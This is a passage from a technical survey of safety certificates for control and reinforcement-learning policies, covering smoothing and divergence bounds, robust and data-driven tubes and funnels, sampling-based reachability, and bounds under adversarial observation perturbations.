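where $f$ is a convex function with $f(1) = 0$. The attacker's budget and the noise level determine a limit $D$ on this divergence. The certificate is the lowest average reward over all distributions within the limit. There are infinitely many of these, but convex duality reduces the search to two numbers, $\nu$ and $\eta$:

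$$\mathbb{E}_Q[J] \;\ge\; \max_{\nu>0,\;\eta}\; \nu\left(\eta - \mathbb{E}_P\!\left[f^*\!\left(\eta + D - \frac{J}{\nu}\right)\right]\right), \qquad f^*(x) = \max_{y>0}\,(xy - f(y)).$$

The right-hand side contains only an average over runs without an attack, which one can estimate by sampling. Mu and colleagues used 1,000 runs to choose $\nu$ and $\eta$ and 10,000 new ones to compute the bound at 99% confidence. Any choice of $\nu$ and $\eta$ gives a valid bound, but a poor choice gives a looser one.

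Their certificates were tighter than those of Kumar and colleagues, especially in Freeway with large perturbations, though the gap narrowed as the noise increased. The improvement applies to rewards with many possible values, because the earlier formula is already the best possible for the yes-or-no question of safety. A badly chosen divergence makes the result worse. For the run of 100 steps, for example, total variation distance gives 0.31 instead of 0.63.

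Mu and colleagues also certify policies against an attacker who changes a limited number of actions, by randomising the policy's actions instead of its observations. The proof by Kumar and colleagues could also apply to noise on actions, since it treats everything except the noise and the perturbation as a black box. With Gaussian noise on a drone's thrust commands, it would cover gusts that act like a wrong command, but the certified probability would fall over time in the same way.

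An average can hide a few disastrous runs. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, therefore certify a measure that gives more weight to bad runs:

$$U = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta R}\right], \qquad \beta < 0.$$

Here $R$ is the total reward of a run. For small $|\beta|$, $U$ is roughly the average reward minus $|\beta|/2$ times its variance. The calculation follows Mu and colleagues.

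If a run earns 1 for safety and 0 otherwise, $U$ depends only on the probability of safety and adds no information. It is more useful when $R$ is minus the largest drift in the run. A certified lower bound $\underline{U}$ then also limits the probability of a large drift:

$$P(\text{drift} \ge r) \le e^{\beta(r + \underline{U})}.$$

With $\beta = -10$ and $\underline{U} = -0.5$, for instance, the drift reaches 1 in at most 0.7% of runs.

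Li and colleagues tested policies for landing a spacecraft, balancing a pole and maintaining a machine. Policies trained to avoid risk generally had higher certified bounds, especially under large perturbations. In the landing task, the bounds improved as $\beta$ in training went from −0.3 to −0.7 and got worse at −0.8. In the maintenance task, a repair costs 2 and a breakdown costs 5, so a cautious policy repairs earlier. This raises the bound because a slightly wrong reading of the wear is then less likely to change the policy's decision, but too much caution leads to unnecessary repairs.

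To make the calculation tractable, Li and colleagues assume that only the first observation is perturbed. The proof by Kumar and colleagues justifies this assumption when the budget is measured by the plain sum of the perturbations or by the root of their summed squares. Li and colleagues also state their method for higher powers, where the assumption can fail. For example, an error of 0.1 at each of 100 steps has a size of 1 when measured with squares but only 0.32 with fourth powers, so replacing it with a single perturbation of 0.32 would understate the harm. Their experiments used only the plain sum and the squares.

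### A certificate inside a tube

A per-observation certificate can still help to bound drift if a model supplies the missing factor $a$. In the scalar tube example, the feedback $-0.7(x-z)$ halves the error at each step, and the tube has a half-width of 0.2. Suppose the feedback now uses an observation that can be wrong by 0.1. The certificate limits the resulting action error to 0.07. This raises the disturbance bound from 0.1 to 0.17, and the half-width becomes

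$$\frac{0.1 + 0.07}{1 - 0.5} = 0.34.$$

The plan now has to stay within ±0.66 instead of ±0.8, and the planned action within ±0.19 instead of ±0.36. If the observation error exceeds about 0.21, no plan can satisfy the limits.

If a network replaces the feedback, the tube must also cover the difference between the two when the observation is correct. A difference of up to 0.03 would widen the tube further, to 0.4. The per-observation certificate doesn't bound this difference, so bounding it requires a separate proof, such as those for networks that copy a robust controller.

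The certificate must hold wherever the system goes within the tube. A designer can prove this in advance for the whole tube or check it during operation. The check does not require knowing the true state, because the certificate covers the entire box around the observation, which contains that state. If the certified action error exceeds 0.07 at some step, the system has to switch to a backup controller that stays within the limit.

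Smoothing can limit how fast a policy's action changes with its observation, even when the network is too large to analyse. It averages the action over Gaussian noise added to the observation, and a lemma that Wu and colleagues use for Q-values bounds the rate of change of any bounded output averaged this way. For actions between −0.5 and 0.5 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the averaged action changes by at most 1.6 per unit of observation error. An observation error of 0.1 can then change the action by up to 0.16, slightly more than the 0.15 that the tube can absorb. Doubling the noise reduces that 0.16 to 0.08. But the state has to stay within ±1, and with that much noise the averaged policy may respond only weakly to the state. The designer would have to check again that the feedback still makes errors shrink.

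### What each method needs and returns

In the table below, "stabilising feedback" means that the proof needs a feedback law under which errors shrink or stay bounded.

| Method | Model | Disturbance bound | Stabilising feedback | Safe set | Horizon | Worst case or probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tube MPC | yes | per step | yes | terminal set | unlimited | worst case, for the drift |
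| Funnel (SOS) | yes, polynomial | per moment, if included | yes | goal region at the outlet | length of the trajectory | worst case, for the drift |
| Predictive safety filter | yes | per step | yes, for the tube | terminal safe set | unlimited | worst case, for the limits |
| Reachable sets of a trained policy | yes | per step, if included | no, but the sets may grow without it | only to compare with the result | fixed | worst case, for the state |
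| Invariant set of a trained policy | yes | per step, if included | yes, the policy itself | computed by the method | unlimited | worst case, for the state |
| Worst-case action values | no | observation error | no | no | one decision | worst case, for the network's own estimates |
| Certified radius | no | none, the radius is the result | no | no | one observation | worst case, with statistical confidence |
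| Search through changed actions | deterministic simulator | observation error per step | no | no | fixed, from one start | worst case, for the reward |
| Policy smoothing | no, only runs | total over the run | no | only to define success | fixed, fades with length | probability of the outcome |
| Divergence bounds | no, only runs | total over the run | no | only to define the reward | fixed, fades with length | average or risk-averse reward |

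## Tubes estimated from data, from 2018

A tube needs a model and a disturbance bound. Engineers often have neither, but they usually have data or can collect it. They can use the data to learn a model, bound the model's error and build the usual tube, but this requires an assumption about states that nobody has measured. They can also fit a tube directly to recorded runs, without a model, if they make an assumption about future runs.

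### Learning the model's error

Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration*, split the dynamics into an approximate model $h$, for example from physics, and an unknown error $g$:

$$x^+ = h(x,u) + g(x,u).$$

They estimate $g$ with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that returns a prediction $\mu_n$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_n$ for every state and action after $n$ measurements. The standard deviation is small near the measurements and grows with distance from them. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true error satisfies

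$$|g - \mu_n| \le \beta_n\sigma_n, \qquad \beta_n = B + 4\lambda\sqrt{\Gamma_n + 1 + \ln(1/\delta)}$$

for all states and actions at once. Here $B$ limits how complicated $g$ may be, in a norm that grows when $g$ varies quickly, $\lambda$ is the noise level of the measurements, and $\Gamma_n$ is the most information that $n$ measurements could give about $g$.

The tube consists of ellipsoids. To get from one to the next, the method pushes the current ellipsoid through a linear approximation of the dynamics and enlarges the result to allow for an error of

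$$\beta_n\sigma_n + \tfrac12 L_{\nabla h}\, l^2 + L_g\, l$$

in each state variable. The distance $l$ runs from the ellipsoid's centre to its furthest point, $L_{\nabla h}$ limits how fast the slope of $h$ can change, and $L_g$ limits how fast $g$ can change.

Every plan must end in a known safe region with a backup controller, as in a predictive safety filter. For a car, this region could be the middle of the lane at low speed. The first data come from inside the region. Koller and colleagues acknowledge that such a region and controller are hard to find for general systems. They used the method to explore the dynamics of a simulated pendulum.

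### Why measurements can't confirm the assumption

Koller and colleagues point out that no method can give reliable error estimates for an arbitrary $g$. Suppose the linear example has an unknown error $g(x)$, so that $x^+ = 1.2x + u + w + g(x)$. Engineers measure $g$ in still air at states 0.1 apart and find zero every time. If $g$ can change by at most 1 per unit of state, it can't exceed 0.05 between the measurements. With $K = -0.7$ and disturbances of up to 0.1, the tube then has a half-width of $(0.1+0.05)/0.5 = 0.3$. If $g$ can change by 10 per unit, it can reach 0.5 between the measurements, and the half-width is 1.2, which exceeds the state limit of 1.

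The measurements are the same in both cases. They could disprove a limit on the rate of change, if two neighbouring values differed by too much, but they can't prove one. The Gaussian process doesn't remove this problem. If its settings are fixed, its standard deviation depends on where engineers took measurements but not on the values they measured, so surprising values don't widen the tube.

Other methods, such as the one in *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data*, assume that the dynamics are a weighted sum of functions from a known list. The list may include unnecessary functions, but it must include every function in the true dynamics. Suppose the list lacks a cubic term and the true system contains $0.1x^3$. Data from within ±0.1 of the target would hardly reveal the mistake, because the term is at most 0.0001 there. At the state limit, the term is 0.1, as large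 as the worst gust.

### A linear model from finite data

Earlier adaptive tube controllers started with a set of models that the designer assumed to contain the true one. Lei, Siriya and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-based Homothetic Tube MPC with Non-Asymptotic Guarantees*, compute this set from data instead. They assume linear dynamics and collect all the entries of the unknown matrices $A$ and $B$ in $\theta^*$. A small random signal added to the actions makes the data informative, and regularised least squares gives an estimate $\hat\theta_k$ after $k$ samples. With a chosen probability, its error is at most

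$$\frac{\sqrt{\gamma}\,\|\theta^*\| + \sigma\sqrt{c_1 + c_2\ln(1+c_3k)}}{\sqrt{c_4(k-1)+\gamma}},$$

where $\gamma$ is the weight of the regularisation, $\sigma$ describes the noise, and $c_1$ to $c_4$ are constants that the designer can compute. Halving the error takes roughly four times as much data. At every step, the controller intersects the new set of possible models with the old one, so the set never grows. It then plans with a homothetic tube, whose cross-section keeps its shape but changes size, that covers every model in the set.

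The formula contains the size of $\theta^*$, which the engineers are trying to estimate, so they have to assume an upper limit for that size. They also need a known bound on the disturbance. They can't use the largest disturbance in the data as this bound, because a gust that occurs once in 1,000 steps has an 82% chance of not appearing in 200 samples. The proof also requires disturbances that average zero and are independent from one step to the next, which excludes a wind that blows from one side for several seconds.

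Lei and colleagues tested the controller on a simulated unstable system with two state variables, after collecting 200 samples. The random signal used up to 5% of the actuator's limit. The state followed the plan inside the tube and stayed within all limits.

### A funnel from a digital twin

A digital twin is a simulation model of a particular machine. Shakeri and Mesbahi (2025), in *Robust Data-Driven Control for Nonlinear Systems Using their Digital Twins*, plan a trajectory on the twin and use data from the real machine to build a funnel around it. They divide the trajectory into segments. Towards the end of each segment, the controller adds small random actions and records how the machine deviates from the plan. It then solves a convex programme to find, for the next segment, one feedback matrix and one ellipsoid that work for every linear model consistent with the data.

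The proof assumes known limits on the twin's error and on how fast the linearised dynamics change, and these limits must hold for all permitted states and actions. In the example of a simulated two-joint robot arm, Shakeri and Mesbahi estimated the limits by sampling near the planned trajectory, but the arm started with both joints two radians away from the plan.

The numbers also show that the theorem can't have certified the funnels in this example. They allow the linearised dynamics to change by 3.64 per step, and the proof has to cover changes over 199 steps, or 724 in total. The permitted models then include one with 724 added to every diagonal entry of $A$ and one with 724 subtracted, and no single feedback matrix can stabilise both. The test result is still encouraging. The twin's parameters were wrong by up to 10%, yet the arm tracked the plan within its limits, while the twin's own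 controller repeatedly broke them.

### Fitting a tube to runs

The alternative needs no equations. Engineers let the finished policy control the system many times, with random starting states and disturbances, and record the runs. They can then fit the tube in several ways:

- Scenario optimisation picks the smallest tube of a chosen shape that contains all the runs, or all but a few.
- Conformal prediction starts with a tube of fixed shape, calculates how much each run would require it to grow or shrink, and picks a size that is enough for a chosen share of the runs.
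- The holdout method takes a tube from any source and counts how many fresh runs leave it.

All of these methods guarantee, with confidence $1-\beta$, that a new run leaves the tube with probability at most $\varepsilon$. The confidence is below 1 because disturbances may have been unusually small in the recorded runs, which would make the estimated tube too narrow.

For the holdout method, the calculation is short. If a run leaves the tube with a probability of more than $\varepsilon$, the chance that $M$ independent runs all stay inside is less than $(1-\varepsilon)^M$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon M}$. Setting this equal to $\beta$ gives the bound that Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method*, use when no run leaves the tube:

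$$\varepsilon \le \frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{M}.$$

With $\beta$ at one in a million, 99% requires 1,382 fresh runs and 99.9% requires 13,816. If each run takes 100 steps at 30 steps a second, that is 77 minutes or 13 hours of flying. If one of the 1,382 runs leaves the tube, the bound on the probability of leaving it only rises from 1% to 1.2%.

As in the random trials of Hertneck and colleagues, the number of runs needed does not depend on the number of state variables. It does not depend on the size of the policy's network either. A policy that steers by camera and was trained by reinforcement learning needs no more runs than a linear controller, which is a major advantage over verification.

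Using the same runs to choose the tube and certify it takes more data than using separate runs. If scenario optimisation chooses a separate half-width for each of 30 time steps, its standard bound requires about 6,300 runs for 99%. Dietrich and colleagues found a similar difference for a simulated quadrotor with six state variables and 3,000 runs. Fitting the set of final states to 1,000 runs and testing it on the other 2,000 gave a bound of 1.9% and took less than a minute. A scenario method that used all 3,000 runs for both steps gave 5.1% and took five and a half hours.

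Conformal prediction needs only 99 runs to produce a tube that contains 99% of new runs on average, but this average is over many repetitions of the whole procedure. For any one batch of 99 runs, there is a 37% chance that the tube contains less than 99% of new runs. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak, 2026) shows that conformal prediction and scenario optimisation produce the same sets and equivalent guarantees when both use the same confidence level. It also corrects a mistake in earlier work, which set the conformal error rate after counting how many runs left the set, although the rate must be fixed in advance.

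*On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) describes other methods, which inflate each sampled run into a tube that also covers neighbouring runs, often using a Lipschitz constant. In principle this can lead to a worst-case guarantee, but Dietrich and colleagues (2025) argue that it always requires extra assumptions about the dynamics and a number of runs that grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

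### The conditions behind the percentage

All these bounds assume that new runs come from the same distribution as the recorded ones. The drift example with $a = 0.95$ and disturbances of up to 1 cm shows how much this assumption matters. If every gust pushes 1 cm to the left or right at random, the drift at any one moment stays within about ±10 cm in 99.9% of runs. A tube that contains whole runs must be somewhat wider, perhaps ±12 cm, but still much narrower than the worst-case tube of ±20 cm.

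If the gusts all blow from the same side, they push the drone out of the ±12 cm tube in 18 steps, or 0.6 seconds, even though none of them is stronger than before. The recorded runs contained no such sequence, so the 99.9% figure doesn't apply to this wind.

The failure probability also means different things in the two approaches. In Koller and colleagues' method, a failure probability of 0.1% is the chance that the learned error bound is wrong. If the bound is right, the system stays safe for as long as it operates. In a fitted tube, 0.1% is the risk for each new run, so the chance that at least one of 1,000 runs leaves the tube can be as high as 63%.

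### TubeDAgger

A tube fitted to an expert's runs can also show when a learner needs help. In LazyDAgger, a later version of the imitation method DAgger, the expert takes over when a classifier predicts a large difference between the learner's action and the expert's. *TubeDAgger* (Lemmel, Kranzl and colleagues, 2025) replaces the classifier with a tube around the expert's runs. The expert takes over when the state is, for example, more than 80% of the way from the tube's centre to its edge, and hands back control below 50%. This rule limits drift, so the learner may act differently from the expert as long as it stays close to the expert's runs.

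The experts were policies trained by reinforcement learning on simulated robots. Lemmel and colleagues give two conflicting lists of how often control switched between expert and learner before the learner solved the task. For a four-legged robot, the first list gives 187 switches for TubeDAgger and 242 for LazyDAgger, while the second gives 10 and 172. In both lists, TubeDAgger needed fewer switches on every task that both methods solved. Its final reward was 3% and 10% lower on the two walking and running tasks, 8% higher for a double pendulum and equal for a single one.

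The tube is a weak safety certificate because Lemmel and colleagues computed it at only 80% confidence, and because it describes where the expert normally goes, not the states from which the expert can recover. They suggest computing a second tube for the trained learner and checking that it lies inside the expert's. If it does, the learner is as safe as the expert, with the probability that the second tube holds.

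### A funnel learned from demonstrations

In *Learning Input-Constrained Funnel Controllers from State Trajectory Data*, Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2026) learn a funnel and a new controller together, using only the states from demonstrations, not the actions. The funnel's half-width $\rho_i(t)$ for each state variable must lie between two percentiles of the demonstrated values, so a few extreme runs don't widen it. The method also needs an approximate model with known error limits.

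The proof uses the function

$$V = \tfrac12\sum_i \operatorname{artanh}^2\!\left(\frac{x_i}{\rho_i(t)}\right),$$

which tends to infinity as the state approaches the funnel's edge. If $V$ falls whenever the state is near the edge, the state can't get out. The software checks this condition only at the demonstrated states, with a margin $\mu$, so the result is not yet an invariant funnel.

Trakas and colleagues prove invariance under either of two further conditions. One requires actuators strong enough for the worst case in the whole funnel. The other requires dense data. If $h$ is the time between samples, $r$ the largest distance from a state near the edge to a suitable sample, and $L$ the Lipschitz constant of the rate at which $V$ changes, then the funnel is invariant if

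$$L\,(h + r) < \mu.$$

In their simulation of two connected water tanks, $\mu$ is 0.1 and the samples are 0.018 seconds apart. Even with a sample at every possible state, $L$ would have to be below 5.6, which is hard to satisfy near the edge, where $V$ becomes infinitely steep. All 20 test runs from new starting states stayed inside the funnel, but at the 95% confidence level this is compatible with a failure rate as high as 14%.

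The assumptions and guarantees compare as follows:

| Method | What the designer must assume | Guarantee if the assumptions hold |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian-process tube | smoothness, noise level, a safe region with a backup controller | all steps together, with a chosen probability |
| Least-squares tube | linear dynamics, bounded independent disturbances, a limit on the parameters | all steps together, with a chosen probability |
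| Digital-twin funnel | limits on the twin's error and on changes in the dynamics | worst case, along the planned trajectory |
| Tube fitted to runs | new runs under the same conditions | a chosen share of runs, for the length of a run |
| Funnel from demonstrations | an approximate model, and strong actuators or dense data | worst case, for the length of the demonstrations |

### When someone changes the observations

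An attacker who manipulates a policy's observations changes the policy's actions and therefore the distribution of its runs. A tube fitted to undisturbed runs carries no guarantee for runs from the new distribution.

Pantazis and Chong (2026), in *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees*, add a margin for such changes. They fit a tube that contains the recorded runs even after an adversary shifts each one by up to a distance $R$. A penalty term allows them to leave out a few runs to keep the tube small. They then bound the probability that an adversary can push a new run out of the tube with a shift of at most $R$, and call this bound $\bar\varepsilon$.

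The margin also helps if the conditions change. Let $m$ be the average distance by which one would have to move the old runs to turn their distribution into the new one (the Wasserstein distance). Moving a run that was safe with its margin out of the tube takes a shift of more than $R$. With an average shift of $m$, this can happen to at most a share $m/R$ of the runs, so

$$P(\text{a run leaves the tube}) \le \bar\varepsilon + \frac{m}{R}.$$

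In the simulation, the starting states and disturbances changed only slightly, with standard deviations about 5% larger and small shifts in the averages. The limit on $m$ was 0.0243. With the margin of 0.03 from the first experiment, the second term would be 0.81, which makes the bound almost useless. Reducing that term to 0.01 would take a margin of 2.43, several times the range of the starting states. The share of runs that left the tube was always below the bound.

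More seriously, this adversary acts on finished runs, outside the feedback loop. A real attacker changes an observation, the policy responds with a wrong action, and the dynamics shrink or magnify the effect. For the policy $u = -0.5x$ with observation errors of up to 0.1, a margin of $R = 0.1$ at each step is enough on the system $x^+ = x + u$, but on $x^+ = 1.6x + u$ the same attack can move the state by 4.9 within 25 steps. To choose $R$, the designer must already know how far an attack can make the system drift, which is what the tube was supposed to bound.

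A tube estimated from runs in which a simulated attacker manipulates the observations accounts for the attack's effects through the feedback loop, but it covers only attackers who behave like the simulated one. Smoothing certificates cover every attacker within a total budget, but their guarantee weakens as the run gets longer.
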